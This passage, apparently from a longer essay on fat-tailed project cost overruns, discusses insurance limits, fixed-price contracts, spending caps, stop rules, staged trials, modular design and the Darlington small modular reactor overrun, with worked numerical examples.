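Insurers can pool project risks more safely if they limit what they pay. *Asymptotic Analysis of Optimal Diversification in Catastrophe Risk Pooling* (2025) models pools in which each contract has an attachment point, where cover begins, and a limit, where it ends. A limit gives the insurer's losses a finite variance, so the average loss per contract becomes predictable across enough independent contracts. If the mean project loss were infinite, no premium could match the expected payments on a contract without a limit.

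The owner still bears the most extreme costs, those above the policy's limit. Suppose a policy covers the part of an IT project's cost between two and ten times the estimate. Under the fitted curve with α = 1.3, the policy covers only 38 percent of the expected cost beyond twice the estimate, and the owner bears 62 percent. If α were 3, the owner would bear only 4 percent.

A fixed-price contract is similarly limited by the contractor's ability to pay, though the contract may not state this limit. In an example in *Here, There Be Dragons*, Smart treats a $10 million fixed-price avionics contract as carrying no risk for the government. That holds only if the contractor can afford to finish the work and the government does not change what it wants. *Triage the Subprojects* (Koellner, 2024) notes that US government contingency covers risks within a project but outside its contract, so some risk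 remains with the government from the start.

Suppose a contractor agrees to build an IT system for £120 million and can lose £80 million before going bankrupt. It can finish the system only if the cost stays below £200 million. If the estimate was £100 million and the 2022 curve applies, the cost has an 11 percent chance of exceeding that limit. When it does, it exceeds the limit by an average of about £670 million. An owner who must have the system at any price therefore faces an expected cost of about £71 million beyond the contract price. Losses on the contractor's other projects would increase the risk.

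The American reactor builder Westinghouse, for example, agreed to build four reactors at two plants, in Georgia and South Carolina, under largely fixed-price terms, and filed for bankruptcy in March 2017 after their costs rose. Its parent company, Toshiba, had guaranteed its obligations and agreed to pay the Georgia plant's owners about $3.7 billion. The owners took over the work and finished in 2024. The total cost was more than $30 billion, up from an original figure of about $14 billion, and Toshiba's payment covered less than a quarter of the increase. The South Carolina owners abandoned their two reactors after spending about $9 billion. The guarantee was valuable, but the owners and their customers still bore much of the loss, and one contractor's failure hit both plants at once.

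A national treasury can absorb larger losses than an agency or a contractor because it can borrow and spread the cost over many taxpayers, although this does not reduce the total. A treasury also ends up with many of the risks that others cannot bear, including those of contractors that fail during the same recession. Before treating fixed prices as certain, it should therefore check how much each major contractor could lose without going bankrupt, and add up the public projects that depend on that contractor.

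## Limiting the largest possible loss

Even with insurance or a fixed-price contract, the owner bears the most extreme costs, which exceed the insurer's limit or the contractor's ability to pay. Owners can also limit these costs directly by making sure that no project can cost more than they can afford to lose. They can do this without knowing how bad the worst case could be, as long as they can stop the project before it reaches that amount.

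### What a cap does

Suppose a project's cost follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and α = 0.9, so the mean is infinite. If the owner always stops spending at c, the expected spend is

1 + ∫<sub>1</sub><sup>c</sup> x<sup>−α</sup> dx = 1 + (c<sup>1−α</sup> − 1)/(1 − α)

Every project costs at least 1, and the integral adds up the chances of reaching each higher level of spending. The last column of the table shows how many independent projects are needed to reduce the standard error of the average to 10 percent of the mean.

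| Owner stops at | Expected spend | Chance of stopping unfinished | Projects needed for a reliable average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 12.6% | 71 |
| 100 | 6.8 | 1.6% | 510 |
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 0.2% | 2,900 |
| Never | infinite | 0% | no number is enough |

A low cap on losses makes the average usable with fairly few projects. Raising the cap from 10 to 1,000 only triples the expected spend, but it makes the largest possible loss a hundred times larger. An owner should therefore set the cap mainly according to how large a loss it could survive.

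The owner also has to enforce the cap. If an owner breaks a cap of 10 in one case out of ten and then stops only at 1,000, the expected spend rises from 3.6 to 4.3, but the worst loss rises from 10 to 1,000.

A cap also helps when the mean is finite. Under the curve fitted to IT costs in 2022, stopping any project whose cost reaches five times its estimate would end about 3 percent of projects and remove 76 percent of the expected cost beyond twice the estimate. However, most stopped projects deliver little or nothing.

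### Stop rules

A stop rule is a condition, agreed before work starts, under which the owner ends the project. Agreeing on it early matters because managers who have already spent a lot tend to keep going.

The simplest rule sets a limit on spending, but it can stop the wrong projects, because the decision to continue should depend on the remaining cost compared with the value of the finished project. If a bridge has cost £250 million against an estimate of £100 million and needs another £20 million to open, the owner should probably finish it. If another has cost only £90 million but needs £400 million more, the owner should probably stop, even though it is still under budget.

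However, estimates of the remaining cost are easy to bias, and fat tails make optimistic ones especially doubtful. Under the fitted IT curve, only about 12 percent of projects that reach three times their original estimates finish for less than 10 percent more than they have already spent. The median project at that point needs another 2.1 times its original estimate, and the average further cost is 10 times the original estimate. A sensible compromise is to get an independent estimate of the remaining cost when spending reaches the limit, and to stop unless that estimate justifies continuing. This is more accurate than an automatic stop but gives managers more room to argue.

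Some owners cannot do without the result. A tax agency that abandons a new payment system still needs one, so it must try again. The next table shows the stopping point that gives the lowest average total cost, including the cost of abandoned attempts. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that their costs follow the same Pareto distribution, with a minimum of 1.

| α | Average cost without stopping | Best stopping point | Attempts abandoned | Average total cost with stopping |
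|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.50 | 4.5 | 1% | 1.49 |
| 1.5 | 3.00 | 3.4 | 16% | 2.28 |
| 1.3 | 4.33 | 3.3 | 21% | 2.54 |
| 0.9 | infinite | 3.1 | 36% | 3.44 |

Starting again saves almost nothing at α = 3 but cuts the average cost by about 40 percent at α = 1.3. The saving depends on the cost of the new attempt being independent of the cost of the first. If the tax law is too complicated for any supplier to program cheaply, a second attempt will probably go as badly as the first.

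Abandoning a project also costs money. Victoria paid A$380 million in compensation after it canceled the 2026 Commonwealth Games, about 15 percent of the original A$2.6 billion estimate. An owner who stops halfway through a tunnel has to pay to make it safe. If abandoning a project would cost twice the original estimate, a rule to stop spending at five times the estimate limits the total loss to seven times the estimate.

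A stop rule is useless when the owner cannot abandon the project. Olympic hosts are close to this position and can limit their losses only before they sign. Flyvbjerg and colleagues therefore suggest that declining to host may be the most effective protection, and many cities have done so. Only Almaty and Beijing remained as candidates for the 2022 Winter Games.

### Stages and small trials

Staged commitment means approving one part of a project at a time and deciding after each part whether to continue. Suppose a computer system would be worth £180 million to its owner. It has an 80 percent chance of costing £100 million and a 20 percent chance of costing £700 million, and the owner cannot stop after signing the main contract. The expected cost is £220 million, so the owner should not sign.

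A £10 million trial that reliably revealed the true cost would change the decision. The owner would go ahead only in the 80 percent of cases where the system is cheap, gaining £80 million before the cost of the trial. The expected gain after paying for the trial would be £54 million. If the trial missed half of the expensive cases, the expected gain would fall to £2 million.

A trial should include the parts of a project most likely to go wrong. If problems spread through links between components, a trial without those links can miss the main risk. Managers may prefer to begin with an enthusiastic office and simple cases because that produces early success, but such a trial provides little information about what happens when 200 offices share the same data.

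Dividing a project into stages takes time, and suppliers may charge more if the owner can leave after each stage. The stages protect the owner only if a project can fail a review. If an agency's reviews have let all of its last 50 projects continue, they are probably just a reporting procedure and don't limit the agency's losses.

### Modular design

Modular design can make it much cheaper to stop a project partway, because the finished parts may be usable on their own. An owner who stops halfway through building a solar farm may have half a solar farm, while a half-built nuclear reactor is of no use. Suppose a solar farm consists of 100 blocks estimated at £1 million each, and each turns out to cost £3 million. After ten blocks the owner has spent £30 million, knows the real cost and has a tenth of the planned capacity.

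Modularity may also make large overruns less likely. The parts of a module depend strongly on each other but only weakly on other modules, so a problem inside one should not spread far. In their 2026 comparison, Flyvbjerg and colleagues call something "modular native" if it is made of repeated basic units from its conception. For example, solar cells form panels, panels form arrays, and arrays form farms. The researchers put solar, wind, electricity transmission and pipelines in this category and compared them with the other 19 project types in their database. The last column below excludes IT from the comparison group.

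| | Four modular types | 19 other types | 18 other types, without IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 612 | 10,399 | 5,039 |
| Mean cost ratio | 1.12 | 1.54 | 1.33 |
| Share above 1.5 | 8.3% | 18.7% | 19.1% |
| Tail exponent | 2.63 | 0.97 | not published |

IT projects make up about half of the comparison group. Without them, the gap between the two means falls from 42 percentage points to 21. The difference in the share of large overruns remains, so IT projects do not explain all of the difference between the groups. The exponents are weaker evidence, since IT projects alone could have brought the second exponent below 1.

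The choice of the four types is a more serious problem. There is no accepted measure of modularity, so Flyvbjerg and colleagues used their own judgment to decide which types were modular, and the four they chose have the lowest average overruns. Those four would beat the rest whether or not modularity was the reason.

Pipelines make up 437 of the 612 modular projects and about 42 of the 51 with cost ratios above 1.5. They did about as well as roads, which are in the other group. The mean cost ratio is 1.14 for pipelines and 1.15 for roads, and 9.6 percent of pipelines and 10.0 percent of roads had ratios above 1.5. Solar, wind and transmission did better, with a combined mean of 1.08 and about 5 percent of projects above 1.5. But these are all electricity projects, and they may have gone well for reasons other than modularity, such as simple sites or mature equipment.

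Software is an awkward case for the theory. Programmers build it from modules that they can copy at almost no cost, yet IT has the fattest fitted tail. Large IT systems may be modular only in appearance, because their components have many links. To test that explanation, researchers need to measure modularity without looking at the overruns. Comparing factory-made and conventional buildings of the same kind, for example, would be a better test of the theory than comparing solar farms with the Olympics.

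Repetition has a risk of its own, since a design fault in a standard module affects every copy. An owner who installs 100 identical turbines at once may have to repair all 100. Installing five first and running them for a year would limit the damage but delay the other 95.

### The Darlington reactor

Ontario Power Generation (OPG), a utility owned by the province, is building the first of four small modular reactors planned at Darlington. The reactor is a 300-megawatt BWRX-300, a GE Vernova Hitachi model that nobody has built before. In May 2025 the province approved a C$20.9 billion budget for all four reactors and the start of construction on the first. The first was to cost C$7.7 billion, including C$1.6 billion for infrastructure that all four would share.

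In November 2026, OPG said it no longer expected to finish the first reactor within that budget or by its target date of October 2030. It attributed the problem to GE Vernova Hitachi's unfinished engineering work and its effects on construction and suppliers (World Nuclear News, *OPG set to revise timeline and cost of first SMR unit*, 2026). A GE Vernova Hitachi spokesperson replied that procurement, construction, inflation and geopolitical risks had also contributed. OPG expects to mostly finish reassessing the cost and schedule by mid-2027. Until then, the size of the overrun is unknown, so Darlington is not yet evidence of an extreme one.

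Calling a project modular isn't enough to limit its largest possible loss. Small reactors give up some of the economies of scale of large ones (Barnard, 2026, *Ontario's SMR Is Late And Over Budget. The Failure Was Predictable*). To make up for this, their builders need standard designs, factory production and many repeat orders. The first reactor of a new design has not yet benefited from repetition, so it may be as risky as any other one-of-a-kind project.

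The budget relied heavily on later reactors being cheaper. Excluding shared infrastructure, the first was budgeted at C$6.1 billion and the other three at an average of C$4.4 billion each. If learning explained the whole drop, costs would have to fall by about 20 percent each time the number of reactors built doubled. Flyvbjerg and colleagues give the same learning rate for solar panels but note that nuclear power has generally become more expensive as companies built more of it. Some of the drop at Darlington may instead come from design work that has to be done only once. The second, third and fourth reactors will be a much better test of modularity than the first.

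Barnard, a longtime critic of small reactors, had published a reference class forecast for Darlington in October 2025. He used uplifts based on past nuclear projects, 67 percent for a P50 and 202 percent for a P80. Applied to the official budget of C$7.7 billion, these would give about C$12.9 billion and C$23.3 billion. The budget already included substantial contingency, so the uplifts count some risks twice unless the estimates for the earlier projects included similar contingency. Even so, a P80 three times the budget was a good reason not to commit to four reactors at once.

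Saskatchewan has limited its exposure by letting Ontario build first. In 2022, its utility, SaskPower, chose the same reactor design as Ontario's Darlington project because it expected to learn from that project, according to Pipeline Online's *Ontario’s SMR project is over time and over budget* (2026). At the time, Saskatchewan's minister suggested a cost of about C$5 billion per reactor, which Ontario's energy minister thought was quite high. Under the 2023 schedule, SaskPower could have watched the first reactor run for a year or two before committing firmly. Because Darlington is delayed, SaskPower must now wait longer or decide with less information. Waiting has drawbacks, but they are probably small compared with a multibillion-dollar overrun.

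Ontario can also still limit its loss by finishing the first reactor and postponing the others if the new assessment is unfavorable. The C$1.6 billion of shared infrastructure would then serve only one reactor, but that cost is much smaller than the C$13.2 billion budgeted for the other three.

### Planning before commitment

Barnard describes Darlington as a violation of Flyvbjerg's rule "think slow, act fast". Changing a half-built reactor costs more than changing a drawing because it means paying people to wait or redo their work. nuclear-news' *Who’ll pay for overruns on the Darlington small modular reactor?* (2026), a reprint of a Globe and Mail article, reports that OPG was spending roughly C$100 million a month on the project and had as many as 1,500 workers on site on a typical day. The first reactor may be at least 14 months late. If spending continued at C$100 million a month, a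 14-month delay would cost about C$1.4 billion, or 18 percent of the budget.

OPG told the newspaper that it had substantially completed the "standard plant design" in December 2025, four months before it set the reactor building's foundation in place. But experts told the newspaper that this differs from a detailed design, which specifies every pipe, cable and weld. An owner who wants to wait for a finished design therefore needs to define "finished" precisely, preferably before anyone is under pressure to start.

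An official report later found that construction of the Flamanville 3 reactor in France also began without a complete set of validated plans. The design kept changing, workers had to redo much of what they had built, and the plant was finished about 12 years late. The AP1000 reactors in Georgia and South Carolina had similar problems. These cases show how an early start can go wrong, but because they are a selection of failures, they do not show how often early starts turn out well.

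The refurbishment of Darlington's four older reactors is a useful contrast because it has the same owner and site. OPG (2026) reported that the last reactor would return to service more than four months ahead of schedule and that the project was under budget, which it credited partly to careful planning. Planning may not fully explain the result, because the workers also had an existing design and could apply what they learned on one reactor to the next. Cost and schedule also don't show how reliably the reactors run after refurbishment. *Three of four reactors at Ontario’s refurbished Darlington nuclear power plant* (McClearn, 2026) reports that one refurbished reactor had its third outage since returning to service in August 2026, and another shut down two days later. Officials had disclosed little about the causes, so the outages may be unrelated to the refurbishment.

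More planning can also lower the ratio of final cost to estimated cost without saving any money. A project estimated at £100 million that ends up costing £200 million has a ratio of 2.0. If another year of planning had raised the estimate to £160 million before the decision to build, the same final cost would give a ratio of 1.25. The better estimate is still valuable, because the owner might have chosen not to build at £160 million.

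Slow planning reduces the possible loss only if the owner can still withdraw from the project. A city that wins the Olympics takes on its main obligations about seven years before the opening ceremony, so planning slowly after the win only prolongs its exposure. Flyvbjerg and colleagues note that little happens in the first two or three years after many winning bids, and they recommend a shorter delivery phase with more standardized solutions. Their advice is compatible with slow planning if the city does that planning before it bids.

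### Margins beyond the record

When an owner can neither stop nor shorten a project, a large safety margin may be the best protection left. Flyvbjerg and colleagues give the example of the extra height that the British hydrologist Harold Edwin Hurst recommended for the Aswan High Dam in Egypt.

Their version of the story is misleading because Hurst mainly studied long runs of dry and wet years, not single extreme floods. He wanted to know how much water a reservoir must hold to supply the average flow every year. If annual flows were independent and normally distributed, a reservoir meant to last 100 years would need to hold about 12.5 times the standard deviation of the annual flow. Hurst's formula, based on long natural records, gives about 17 times the standard deviation.

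The extra capacity, almost 40 percent, was therefore calculated from past data rather than added as a margin for the unknown. Hurst had also favored storing water in the lakes of East Africa before Egypt adopted the High Dam. Soviet engineers produced the dam's final design. His work shows that planners who wrongly assume yearly river flows are independent build reservoirs that are too small, but it provides little evidence about fat tails.

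Margins can be useful, but they need to be very large when the tail is fat. To cover nine out of ten new records, a margin has to reach 2.2 times the old record at α = 3, 4.6 times at α = 1.5 and 5.9 times at α = 1.3. A dam builder may be able to pay for some extra height, but a government can hardly set aside several times the worst overrun in history for every project. It can instead keep its debt low enough to borrow in an emergency.

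Gritsenko and colleagues compare such precautions to tsunami walls, which protect a coast even though nobody can predict when a tsunami will come or how large it will be. Precautions like these reduce the need for forecasts but do not remove it. They are right that the date doesn't matter much, but someone still has to estimate the size of the waves to choose the height of the wall. In 2011, waves of about 14 meters struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, whose defenses were designed for waves of less than 6 meters.

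### Making those who set the requirements pay

Costs are harder to limit when the organization that decides what to build does not pay for overruns, as with the International Olympic Committee. Flyvbjerg and colleagues propose that the committee pay at least 10 percent of any overrun from its own funds, each year as the overrun occurs, and that cities refuse to host the Games without such an agreement.

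This would give the host little direct protection. If a Games budgeted at $5 billion had the average overrun of 172 percent, the committee would pay $860 million and the host would still owe $7.7 billion of the overrun. The main benefit would have to come from the committee dropping expensive requirements. The committee would also have a reason to question bids that look too cheap. But a host could still bid low to win and then pass part of the cost to the committee, so the agreement would need an independent estimate as its baseline.

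The partners at Darlington already share some risk, because OPG can withhold part of the fees of GE Vernova Hitachi, the engineering firm AtkinsRéalis and the construction company Aecon if the project misses certain objectives. But a company that can lose only its fee has no further financial reason under the contract to control costs once the fee is gone. If the fees at risk were 5 percent of the budget, or C$385 million, an overrun of 67 percent would be about 13 times as large. Such contracts can discourage ordinary overruns, but they provide the least incentive to control costs when overruns are extreme and the owner most needs that incentive.

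### When fat tails are an advantage

Limiting losses can go too far if it also prevents large gains. In research and in investments in new companies, most attempts return little, and a few can make up for all the rest. The investor can lose only the amount invested, and so benefits from a fat tail of gains.

Suppose a research program funds projects at £1 million each. Nine in ten produce nothing, and the payoff from the tenth follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of £5 million and α = 1.5. The average payoff across all projects is £1.5 million, a profit of 50 percent. Only one project in 80 pays more than £20 million, but if payoffs were capped at £20 million, the program would only break even.

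In a program with 100 such projects, there is a 28 percent chance that none pays more than £20 million. A manager who judged the program by its average return so far could easily close it even if it was worth continuing. A rule that stops every project without quick results could also end the most valuable projects if the best ideas develop slowly. The program should therefore limit the amount invested in each project without capping the payoff, and fund many small projects instead of a few large ones.

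The economist Albert Hirschman made a related argument about ordinary development projects in 1967. He thought planners underestimate both the difficulties ahead and their own ability to solve them. These two errors can cancel out, so planners start useful projects they would have rejected if they had foreseen the trouble. He called this the "hiding hand". One of his examples was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh. Soon after it opened, the bamboo it depended on flowered and died, and the operators had to find other supplies.

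Flyvbjerg tested the idea in 2016 on about 2,000 projects. He reported that in nearly four out of five, benefits did not exceed their forecast by enough to match the cost overrun. Errors in cost and benefit therefore do not usually cancel out. But a project can fail this test and still have been worth building. If a project was expected to cost £100 million and bring benefits of £300 million, but actually cost £200 million and brought £250 million, its benefits would still exceed its cost by £50 million.

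People often cite the Sydney Opera House in support of Hirschman. It cost A$102 million against an early estimate of A$7 million, and few people now wish the government had refused to build it. But people remember it because it succeeded, so a fair test would also have to include failures such as abandoned reactors.

Fat tails make Hirschman's argument riskier for most infrastructure, because the possible gains are limited while the costs may not be. A railway tunnel can carry only so many trains, however ingenious its builders are. If it cost ten times the estimate, its benefits would have to be worth at least ten times the estimated cost to justify building it, and few tunnels could provide that much. An owner who underestimates the difficulty is also less likely to arrange a way out. Small trials keep much of what Hirschman valued. They still let people discover unexpected solutions, but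 before the owner has promised to pay whatever the full project costs.
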